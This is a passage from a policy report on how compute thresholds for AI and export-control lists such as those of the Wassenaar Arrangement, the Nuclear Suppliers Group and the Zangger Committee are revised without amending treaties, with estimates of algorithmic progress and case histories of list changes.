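# How compute thresholds and controlled-technology lists are updated without amending a treaty

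## What a technical trigger is and why it goes out of date

Many laws and treaties on dangerous technology apply only above a certain number, or only to items on a list. Such rules combine an obligation with a technical trigger. The obligation is what somebody must do, such as declare a factory, refuse an export licence or report an AI model to a regulator. The technical trigger is the number, list entry or test that determines whether the obligation applies.

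Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state must declare any plant that makes, processes or consumes more than a tonne a year of thiodiglycol, an ingredient of inks and dyes that can also be used to make mustard gas. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states with common export rules, have a strong presumption against exporting any rocket that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. Under the EU AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission if it trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

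A treaty obligation may stay sensible for decades, but its technical trigger can go out of date within a few years, because a chemist synthesises an agent that no list names or engineers learn to get the same performance from less equipment.

### Why the trigger sits outside the main text

Drafters usually put the obligation in the main text, which parliaments ratify, and the trigger in an annex, a control list (a list of goods, software and technology whose export needs a licence) or a secondary rule, where it can be changed through a simpler procedure. The obligation is a political bargain that few governments want to reopen, whereas setting a trigger, such as a concentration or a payload weight, is work for chemists and engineers.

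The other reason is the time an ordinary treaty amendment takes. States have to negotiate and adopt it, then each must ratify it under its own constitution, and it normally binds nobody until enough of them have done so. The parties to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material adopted an amendment in July 2005, and it entered into force in May 2016. The Basel Convention's ban on sending hazardous waste from richer to poorer countries was adopted in 1995 and entered into force in 2019. The Kigali Amendment on refrigerant gases was faster, taking a little over two years.

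Lighter procedures have a price. Whoever may move the trigger may widen or narrow the obligation without a parliament looking at it again, so most procedures come with some form of veto, objection period or exit. States and regulators mainly use six routes:

- In a consensus list revision, the members of an export control regime, which is a group of states that agree common control lists without a binding treaty, change a list only if no member objects.
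- Under tacit approval, a proposed change takes effect unless a state objects by a deadline.
- In a majority vote with opt-out, a set majority adopts the change and any state may declare, by a deadline, that it will not be bound.
- By a delegated act, the European Commission changes non-essential parts of an EU law unless the Parliament or the Council objects.
- By executive rule, a government or agency rewrites the trigger under powers it already holds, in the United States sometimes through an interim final rule, which takes legal effect before the agency has considered public comments.
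- By reinterpretation, a state changes how it applies a trigger and leaves the text as it was.

Fewer treaties let a vote bind every party without ratification or a right to opt out, but the parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances can tighten their reduction schedules this way.

Rules set by executive order can be changed quickly, but also revoked quickly. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that the order also required the Secretary of Commerce to update the technical conditions regularly. President Trump revoked the order, including the threshold, on entering office.

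### Training compute as a trigger

Both the Biden order and the EU AI Act use a compute threshold, a trigger set as an amount of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. United States export rules on AI chips use a measure of speed, total processing performance. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip at its peak rate performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, roughly a thousand such chips would take a year to perform 10^25 operations.

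A developer can estimate a model's total training compute before training starts. For a transformer, the standard design of language models, it is about 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^25 FLOP.

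The connection with capability comes from scaling laws, which are regularities that researchers have found by training models of many sizes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a well-known one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting text. E is a limit that no model's loss can go below, A, B, α and β are constants, and the last two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. More compute allows a larger N and D, which lowers the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks.

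Heim and Koessler also list some administrative advantages of measuring compute. A cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model. A developer using the same methods cannot reduce its compute without ending up with a weaker model. At the chip rental price they assumed in 2024, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 cost about $70 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms.

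A capability threshold, which turns on what a system can do in tests, would be closer to what regulators worry about. The trouble is timing. As MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues, nobody can test a model until it exists, and by then a dangerous one may be beyond containment. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advocates an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

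The case against compute as a trigger is that compute only loosely predicts loss, loss only loosely predicts capability, and capability only loosely predicts harm. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that developers differ by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they need for the same capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements made after the main training run can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, also reduces the compute needed. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a piece in Epoch AI's newsletter, whose writers speak only for themselves, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the compute. The writer notes that the usual count leaves out the compute used to train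 the larger model.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter to identify models for regulators to examine, with later tests determining the safety measures. That seems right for a reporting duty, where setting the threshold a few times too high or too low means some missed models or some needless paperwork. The same error is harder to accept in a prohibition, such as the ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft agreement, because the threshold almost entirely determines what is banned.

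### Two ways a compute threshold ages

The compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that pace, a developer whose largest run is a tenth of the threshold crosses it in about 17 months, and one at 10^25 FLOP reaches 1.25 × 10^27 three years later. Computation is also getting cheaper, with Heim and Koessler citing a doubling of operations per dollar every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of their $7 million run to about $2.6 million after three years. A threshold meant to cover a few rich laboratories starts to cover smaller firms, whose models may by then look ordinary, and the regulator has more files to read. These changes create pressure to raise the threshold.

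Better algorithms and data have the opposite effect, because they deliver the same capability for less compute. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor f every year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP takes 10^25 / f^t after t years. After three years, a threefold yearly fall divides the requirement by 27, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, and a sixfold fall divides it by 216, to about 4.6 × 10^22. A legislator who chose 10^25 FLOP to catch a particular capability would have to keep lowering the number, because developers would reach that capability with far less compute. An amendment as quick as Kigali's would not help much, because during the roughly 26 months it took, the requirement would drop about elevenfold at the slower rate and fiftyfold at the faster one.

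The size of f is very uncertain. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who fitted a scaling law to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. In this law, each parameter and each token counts for more every year. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year, which later writers round up to three. The figure is historical and covers only pre-training, the large first stage of training.

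*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, December 2025), a paper from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, placed 179 models on a single capability scale built from 38 benchmarks. It assumed that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the gain from compute and b is the quality of algorithms and data. In three families of Llama models, each family trained with one recipe, k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. The weak point of this estimate is k, which is based on twelve models. The factor is four using the Llama 2 family alone and twenty using Llama 3.1 alone, and the full range runs from 1 (no reduction) to 50.

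The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025). It measures catch-up progress, meaning how fast the training compute needed to match a capability falls after someone first reaches it. For each of a series of benchmark scores, the post draws a line through the models that successively set records for reaching that score with the least compute. The median slope is a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average is about 60-fold.

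A 60-fold yearly fall, continued for three years, would reduce 10^25 FLOP to under two days' work for a single A100 chip, which is a good reason not to extrapolate the rate that far. The individual slopes also vary widely, from about 2 to about 30,000 in the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* on the forum LessWrong. One reader objected that a method with such a spread is unreliable, and the author replied that dropping two suspect models still left a median of 16. The reader agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up and gave a forecast equivalent to roughly a 13-fold fall over one year. The author expected a 20-fold fall in the coming year.

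The Epoch AI newsletter piece gives a personal best guess of tenfold, counting all stages of training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates and gets only about 2.5-fold, although half the weight goes to the compute needed to run a model, and one of the four concerns image recognition. Its inputs differ from one another by an order of magnitude.

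| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Stated range | What took 10^25 FLOP takes, after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, models of 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6× | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, stitched benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI newsletter, writer's personal best guess | 10× | 2–50× | 10^22 |
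| MIRI, expectation for catch-up | 20× | 2–200× | 1.3 × 10^21 |

When a threshold is meant to guard a fixed capability, catch-up is the measure that matters, because the worry is that a training run below the threshold will achieve what once took a run above it. The lower half of the table is therefore more relevant, though later models may have been tuned to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the fall in compute needed.

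Algorithmic progress may not follow a constant yearly factor. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer designs by experiment and found that the compute savings depend on the size of the training run. In its extrapolation to the largest runs of 2023, 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older type of network to the transformer. Progress of this kind comes in rare jumps, so a rule that lowered a threshold by a fixed percentage every January would be wrong in most years.

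An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works through an extreme case in which better algorithms help only developers who have the compute to exploit them, so capabilities stall once compute stops growing. A hard limit on the size of training runs would then go out of date more slowly, because it would also hold back the gains from better algorithms. The appendix also raises the possibility that researchers held to small runs might get better at small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

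If they do, lowering the number works only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026), which puts the published estimates at 3- to 60-fold a year, accepts that a threshold must come down whenever developers can train catastrophically dangerous models beneath it. But it also says that once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train such a model, governments could not enforce any compute threshold.

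Heim and Koessler say it is not obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. The answer depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to cover whatever the leading laboratories are building, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP should rise with their training runs, to about 1.25 × 10^27 after three years. If the aim is to cover every model with the abilities that once required 10^25 FLOP, it should fall to 3.7 × 10^23 over the same period, even on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. The two results differ by a factor of more than three thousand, and a regulator could not determine which one the legislature wanted by measuring algorithmic progress more accurately.

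## The Wassenaar Arrangement's yearly review of its control lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime for conventional weapons and dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. It replaced CoCom, a committee through which the United States and 16 allies restricted sales to communist countries from 1950 to 1994. Thirty-three states founded the Arrangement in the mid-1990s. It now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia, India, Ukraine and every EU country except Cyprus. China is not a member.

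*Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the Arrangement as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance. Its members agree on two control lists. The Munitions List has 22 categories of items designed for military use. The List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies ranges from special materials through electronics and computers to propulsion, and some of its entries also appear on a stricter Sensitive List. An entry binds exporters only once a government has copied it into law, as in the US Commerce Control List or Annex I of the EU's Dual-Use Regulation.

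Any member of the Wassenaar Arrangement can block an addition to the common lists or a removal from them, so NTI's claim that the Arrangement did away with the veto CoCom members held over list changes needs qualifying. Each government does, however, decide for itself which licences to grant, and it may control more than the common lists require.

### From proposal to national law

Governments make the proposals, although the technical work may begin in industry. For example, the current formula for measuring computer performance came from a committee of company and government representatives that advises the United States Commerce Department, and the United States and Japan proposed it to the other members in 2005. Members' specialists examine proposals in the Experts Group, which prepares recommendations. The plenary, a meeting of all members normally held in Vienna in December, then decides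 by consensus.

The Arrangement can publish its new lists within a day of a plenary. The 2025 plenary met on 3 and 4 December, and the lists were published on 5 December, according to a University of Liège newsletter (2025). Members should then change their own laws as soon as possible. The United States took under five months to update its computer threshold after the 2005 plenary and about eighteen months after the 2009 plenary.

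Most changes are small. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs United States export controls, revised 28 entries to match what members had agreed at a single plenary. Members raised the limit for rechargeable battery cells from 250 to 300 watt-hours per kilogram because batteries had improved. They dropped one type of chip-making equipment because it was widely available and its buyers were overwhelmingly civilian. They also added a kind of signal-generating circuit that neither the purely military nor the dual-use entries covered.

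Some revisions change a number but are not meant to change what is controlled. In 2011, the accuracy limit for certain machine tools went from 6 to 4.5 micrometres because the international standard for measuring accuracy had changed and members converted their limit to the new one. Under the old standard, the lower figure would have relaxed the control by limiting it to more accurate machines. Other revisions settle disagreements over wording. Some members had exempted certain fluids when manufacturers packaged them as medical products, while others had read the same understanding more strictly, so the plenary added a note exempting fluids packaged this way in all member states.

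If members do not agree on a change, or do not meet, the old entry stays in force. They cancelled all their meetings in 2020 because of COVID-19 and kept the 2019 lists. They agreed on updates again in 2021, although the plenary did not meet until the end of 2022, as the chair noted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022).

### The threshold for high-performance computers

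The entry for fast computers has been through this process many times. Its technical trigger is a speed, because military and nuclear laboratories use such machines for research and simulation. Since the 2005 plenary the unit has been Adjusted Peak Performance (APP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) defines it as an adjusted peak rate at which a computer adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more. For a computer with n processors:

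APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak rate, the number of 64-bit operations it completes per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a row of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of adjusted operations per second.

An AMD Opteron processor of 2006, for example, ran at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completed two operations per cycle, or 0.0052 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 WT, so a Cray XT3 supercomputer with 1,024 of these processors scored about 1.6 WT. A Cray X1E with 1,024 vector processors scored 16.6 WT because each processor was faster and vector processors have a higher weight.

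The rules for networks matter as much as the weights. The Cray machines used specially designed networks, so an exporter had to add up all their processors. For servers connected by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, only the fastest server counts. A cluster of four-processor Opteron servers therefore scored 0.00624 WT regardless of how many servers it had.

The earlier measure, Composite Theoretical Performance, had been in use since 1991 and rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By the early 2000s it was ranking them badly. It included operations on short numbers, which cheap processors had begun performing in bulk for multimedia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) states that this overstated scientific capability by up to a factor of two. The old formula also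 failed to distinguish ordinary machines built from mass-market parts from the vector supercomputers that mattered more to national security. Calculating a score sometimes required confidential design data, and even then experts disagreed about the result.

People had been suggesting replacements since 1999. One was to count processors instead of using a formula, and another was to include the speed of memory and of the connections between processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security rejected these because they raised problems of definition or needed still more confidential data. APP is cruder than some of them, but an exporter can usually calculate it from a published data sheet.

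The United States proposed a threshold of 0.75 WT in April 2005, and the plenary accepted it that December. Officials had considered what the Defense and Energy departments used, which machines exporters could realistically control, and what countries of concern could build for themselves. Chinese clusters made from ordinary parts were already on the public list of the world's 500 fastest computers, and a stricter limit would have restricted sales of computing power that China already had. For the related software and technology, members chose 0.04 WT because manufacturers expected to be producing chips of almost that speed by the end of 2007.

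Members then raised the main threshold four times in ten years. The first increase was meant to keep leading-edge computers under control while releasing older ones from it, according to *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), a notice in the Federal Register, the United States government's official journal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) announced the increase agreed in 2013, and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) announced the one agreed in 2015. The table's last two columns convert each threshold into the raw speed of ordinary, non-vector processors and the size of a Cray XT3 built from the Opterons described above.

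| Plenary | Threshold (WT) | Raw speed at weight 0.3 (trillion 64-bit operations per second) | XT3 processors needed to exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 481 |
| 2009 | 1.5 | 5 | 962 |
| 2011 | 3.0 | 10 | 1,924 |
| 2013 | 8.0 | 26.7 | 5,129 |
| 2015 | 12.5 | 41.7 | 8,013 |

Over the decade the threshold rose almost 17-fold, doubling about every two and a half years. If computing power per dollar doubled every 2.1 years, the rate that Heim and Koessler cite, it rose about 27-fold in the same period. By this rough measure, the revisions fell somewhat behind, and they were also uneven. The first increase came after four years, and the United States delayed it further because a 1997 statute required the President to justify the new level to Congress at least 60 days before it took effect. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2009 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2010)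 shows that officials separated the computer threshold from most of the other 2009 changes for this reason.

Members raised the threshold once export controls stopped working on computers below the new level, and never tried to restrict a fixed level of capability. A computer that could simulate a weapon in 2005 could still do so in 2015, but by then many more countries could buy or build one.

Thresholds outside the yearly review fell further out of date. In 2006, US anti-terrorism controls on computers, which have no Wassenaar equivalent, still started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a chip from the 1980s. Officials converted this threshold to 0.00001 WT, and by 2011 it had risen to 0.0128 WT, more than a thousand times higher. Another US rule exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from a special licence review. The exemption stopped covering any controlled computer in 1998,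 when the main threshold rose from 260 to 2,000 MTOPS, but the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that officials had repeatedly overlooked it.

APP is still in use. AMD (2026), for example, publishes APP scores for its server processors. But computing has moved away from what APP measures. AI training relies mostly on arithmetic with numbers shorter than 64 bits, which adds nothing to the score, and standard networks now join processors into very large clusters. Changing the threshold could not fix this, and United States rules on AI chips use total processing performance instead.

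### The intrusion software entry

Members have also used the yearly review to correct their own drafting. In December 2013 they added two kinds of surveillance tool to the dual-use list: equipment that monitors traffic on internet networks, and systems for using "intrusion software". They added the second because companies were selling spyware to governments.

Members defined intrusion software as software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and that also extracts data, alters data, or diverts a program to run instructions from outside. The entry covered the systems that create, command or deliver such software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

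Security researchers do many of the same things as spyware vendors. Someone who finds a flaw in a product often writes code that defeats the product's protections to prove the flaw is real, then explains the method to a manufacturer in another country. On a plain reading of the control list, that explanation was an export of controlled technology. Companies that test their clients' networks by attacking them had similar worries.

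The Bureau of Industry and Security left the cybersecurity entries out of the rule that adopted the other 2013 changes and planned a separate rule for September 2014. It did not publish one until May 2015, and then as a proposal for public comment. The United States normally adopts Wassenaar changes without inviting comments first, on the ground that they concern military and foreign affairs. Researchers and companies objected strongly to the proposal, and in March 2016 the government accepted that members would have to renegotiate the entry.

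The December 2017 plenary exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. It also exempted software that does no more than install updates authorised by a system's owner or administrator. These changes came four years after the original decision and well over a year after the American change of position. Governments that had adopted the 2013 text promptly, as the regime asks, had to apply it in the meantime.

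The episode is a reason to consult the people an entry will affect before the plenary votes on it. It also shows that correcting an entry takes the same consensus as adding one, so a member that blocks new controls today could also block corrections to existing ones.

### What Russia has blocked

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, members have failed to agree on several additions to the lists. Their discussions are confidential, and no public record shows who objected to what, but outside accounts attribute the failures to Russia. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites a Russian veto. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (2025), by the law firm Akin, states that Russia has consistently vetoed additions since the invasion. A January 2024 European Commission White Paper refers only to reports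 that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies.

"Consistently" is probably too strong, since NTI reports that members adopted new controls on supersonic flight technology and submarine propulsion in 2022. The deadlock seems worst for quantum computing and advanced semiconductors. The best public guide to the blocked items is the set of controls that other governments have since adopted on their own. SIPRI says members had proposed and discussed these controls inside the Arrangement. They cover items including quantum computers, electronics that work at very low temperatures and several kinds of chip-making equipment.

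The plenaries have continued to change the lists. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) and *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), the chairs both reported that members had "updated and improved" the lists. According to NTI, members clarified entries on optical sensors, rocket propulsion and encryption in 2023. For 2024, NTI reports updated controls on intrusion software and network surveillance, but no consensus on quantum computing. NTI's date for the 2024 meeting differs from the chair's, so its account of that year deserves some caution.

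The 2025 changes are better documented. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports new or clearer wording on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites. Members also removed certain temperature sensors and underwater vision and lighting systems, which they no longer considered militarily significant. The National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) gives figures for some of the latest export control regime changes. The general power limit for one class of industrial laser doubled from 1 to 2 kilowatts, and the limit for rechargeable battery cells rose from 350 to 500 watt-hours per kilogram. The battery limit had been 300 after the 2011 plenary.

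Many of these changes relax or tidy the lists, as one would expect when a member under sanctions holds a veto. Russia has little reason to oppose releasing goods from control but good reason to oppose new restrictions on technology it wants. Members can therefore keep old thresholds fairly current by consensus while entire new technologies stay off the lists.

The Arrangement scheduled its next plenary for December 2026, its thirtieth anniversary year. No outcome had appeared by 4 December.

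### Adopting the blocked controls anyway

Removing Russia is not a practical option. *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), a report by the trade publication WorldECR, summarises an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia or carry on without it, an idea known as "Wassenaar minus one". The analysts concluded that Russia would neither leave nor vote for its own removal.

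Governments instead began to put the blocked items on their national lists. The Netherlands, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom introduced their own controls, according to Akin, and New Zealand followed in October 2025 with controls on electronics, computers and materials processing. This is legal because Wassenaar members have always been free to control more than the common lists require. But it is new for several members to adopt much the same entries, often from texts that specialists had already discussed in Vienna.

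In September 2024, the United States gave other governments more reason to coordinate in this way. An interim final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security added quantum computers, advanced chip-making equipment, technology for a new generation of transistors and certain metal-printing machines to the American list. The rule also created a licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, which lets companies export a listed item without an individual licence to countries that the Bureau recognises as having adopted an equivalent control on it. Governments that copy an American entry therefore gain easier trade with the United States in that item.

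The EU had a harder legal problem, because Article 17(1) of its Dual-Use Regulation ties changes in the common list to commitments that member states have accepted in the regimes or by treaty. If Russia blocked an entry in Vienna, the Commission seemingly had no commitment to implement. The White Paper proposed that member states confirm that they had committed themselves, as members of the Arrangement, to control the blocked items. The Commission would then add those items by delegated act.

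They gave that confirmation on 23 May 2025, and the Commission adopted the new list on 8 September. The Parliament and the Council then had two months to object, and the list took effect on 15 November. The update contained ordinary regime decisions as well as the blocked items, which went into a separate "500 series". That series included quantum computers and chips with very high computing performance.

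The EU has since updated its list again. Member states accepted further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the Commission announced the resulting update in September, as *The Brussels Times* reported in *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*. The new list took effect on 20 November 2026. It extends the controls to more data-centre chips and to equipment for coating, inspecting and cleaning the materials used in chip-making. It also narrows one of the previous year's entries to cover technology for the key components of quantum computers, but not general quantum-computer technology. The National Law Review attributes no such correction to the regimes. The EU revised its own entry after about a year, compared with four years for the entry on intrusion software.

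These additions affect sanctions as well as licensing. The EU's sanctions against Russia use the same list to define dual-use goods, so adding an item automatically bans its sale to Russia, subject to the exceptions in the sanctions. Removing an item does not necessarily lift the ban, because the sanctions also have their own list.

### Consensus or a smaller group

Consensus gives the common lists a wider reach than any smaller group has achieved. György Molnár, head of the Arrangement's secretariat, described them in a *General Debate Statement* (2026) as "not only a global standard but a public good". The Arrangement updates them every year, publishes them free of charge and discusses them with 45 countries outside its membership. Molnár was speaking for his own organisation, but the EU's list supports his claim, because most of its annual changes still reflect decisions of the regimes,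 even with the 500 series.

Uniform lists also matter to exporters, because a company that needs a licence may lose the sale to a competitor in a country that requires none. A 2011 Federal Register notice on computers argued that differences between members' controls disrupt trade and cause tension between governments. Consensus lets every government see the text and object to it, and usually gives exporters and officials months to prepare, while national controls can appear with much less warning. Akin warns that national controls may leave a patchwork of rules even inside the EU's single market. The common 500 series reduces that risk but does not remove it, since the EU, Britain and the United States can still choose different numbers.

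However, making decisions unanimously at one plenary a year is slow even when every member acts in good faith. If one member is hostile, the plenary may produce nothing on the subjects where the others most want controls. A smaller group can act between plenaries and correct its mistakes without the objector's consent. It also loses little by leaving Russia out of an agreement on advanced chip-making equipment, because Russia wants to buy such equipment and supplies hardly any. The control works if the few countries that make the equipment take part.

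The better arrangement depends on who has to comply. Where a handful of allied countries supply a technology, they can adopt a common threshold among themselves and use the Wassenaar lists for everything else, which is roughly what they now do. SIPRI found no significant effort in 2025 to dismantle the existing instruments. Leaving out a state that vetoes a change would not work for an international limit on AI training meant to restrain rival powers, because the limit would be supposed to cover that state's training runs.

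## How the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group maintain their lists

The Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Australia Group are export control regimes like the Wassenaar Arrangement, one for nuclear technology and the other for chemical and biological weapons. Both revise their lists by consensus, but neither is known to have deadlocked as Wassenaar did over quantum computers and chip-making equipment.

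The Nuclear Suppliers Group has 48 member governments, including the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine. Supplier countries first met in 1975, a year after India exploded a nuclear device and showed that a buyer could misuse technology supplied for peaceful purposes. The Group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna keeps its records, and Germany hosts its website.

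### The trigger list and the dual-use list

The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its first list in 1978. It is called the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. The list covers nuclear material and reactors, enrichment plants and other equipment "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Safeguards are the inspections and accounts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Since 1992, members have also required any buyer without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all its nuclear activities, including those unrelated to the import.

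The dual-use list followed in 1992. It covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses, such as machine tools, vacuum pumps and very strong steels. Exporting these goods does not trigger safeguards. Under the guidelines in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), a member should refuse the export if the goods are for a nuclear explosive or an unsafeguarded nuclear plant in a country without nuclear weapons, or if there is an unacceptable risk that someone will divert them to such a use.

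The Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists handle new technology differently because members drafted them differently. The Group's history, published in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), describes the trigger list as illustrative and the dual-use list as definitive. Officials apply the trigger list by asking what an item was designed to do, so it can cover a new kind of uranium centrifuge that none of its examples describes. Dual-use entries are narrow and often numerical, and an item that does not meet the numerical criteria is not on the list.

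In 2004, Nuclear Suppliers Group members made outdated list entries less dangerous by adopting a catch-all rule, under which governments should have the legal power to stop the export of an unlisted item if it is, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme. The rule helps only if officials or the exporter have some idea of what the buyer intends.

### The Zangger Committee and the limits of a treaty

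An older body, the Zangger Committee, keeps its own trigger list. Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids parties to supply certain equipment to states without nuclear weapons unless the resulting nuclear material is under safeguards. The rule covers equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce plutonium, enriched uranium and similar material, but the treaty does not define "especially designed or prepared". In 1971, fifteen supplier states began meeting in Vienna to agree on a definition, with the Swiss professor Claude Zangger as chair. The IAEA circulated their list in 1974.

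The Committee now has 39 members, including Russia and China. Its decisions are not legally binding, and members apply them through national export law. The Nuclear Suppliers Group built on the Committee's work when it wrote its own trigger list, and in 2007 the Committee adopted procedures to make the two lists easier to keep aligned. The Committee has no dual-use list, because it can list only what Article III.2 covers.

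Members have disagreed about how far Article III.2 reaches. In the late 1970s the Committee added plants for making heavy water, which is rich in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and lets some reactors run on natural uranium. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland thought these plants fell outside the Article and that listing them would implicitly modify the treaty. They did not block the entry, but announced that they would apply it under their commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which does not depend on the treaty's wording. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2016) dates this episode to November 1977, while a Zangger Committee working paper (2026) dates the addition to December 1978.

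The objection could apply to any list that interprets a treaty. Members can add examples of what the treaty already covers without going back to their parliaments, but an addition can go so far that it effectively amends the treaty. The three governments avoided the problem because a second, purely political commitment covered the same plants.

Both bodies publish their lists through the IAEA, which does not approve them. An ambassador writes to the Agency's Director General on behalf of the member governments and asks him to circulate the new text. The Zangger Committee's latest list, for example, appeared in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025) eight days after the date of the letter. The Agency circulated it "for the information of all Member States". Countries outside the two bodies can adopt the lists, but the circular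 does not oblige them to.

### How members change the nuclear lists

A change to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists starts with a proposal from one or more governments. The Consultative Group, a standing body that meets between plenaries, can refer technical questions to the Technical Experts Group. The experts consider whether members should add or delete an entry, whether a numerical limit is obsolete, and whether the lists account for new technology. They make recommendations to the Consultative Group, and changes pass by consensus. The experts work only on questions referred to them, so no rule requires anyone to check every number at fixed intervals.

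Members can also decide without waiting for a plenary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, for example, has implemented a decision that the Group took in December 2009 under "intersessional silent approval procedures". This form of tacit approval saves time, but a single objection still stops the change.

Publication is slower than it used to be. Members agreed on a large set of changes in June 2013, the chair wrote to the IAEA on 18 October, and the Agency issued the new dual-use list on 13 November. Now, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines*, the Group posts a preliminary version of the changes on its website after each yearly plenary, but sends a consolidated text to the IAEA only every three years. Each government decides whether to act on the yearly version or wait for the IAEA circular.

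A presentation by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) reports that the IAEA published the Group's decisions of 2023, 2024 and 2025 together on 21 April 2026. A government that waited for the IAEA circular would have applied the July 2023 changes at least 33 months after members agreed them. The EU did not wait for the circular, and its November 2025 list drew on the Group's dual-use list of July 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

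The Zangger Committee does not revise its list on a yearly schedule. Almost eight years passed between its revisions of March 2000 and February 2008, and almost six between those of February 2020 and November 2025. The 2008 revision included a technical amendment that members had agreed on in June 2006, about 20 months before it was published.

### Iraq and the origin of the dual-use list

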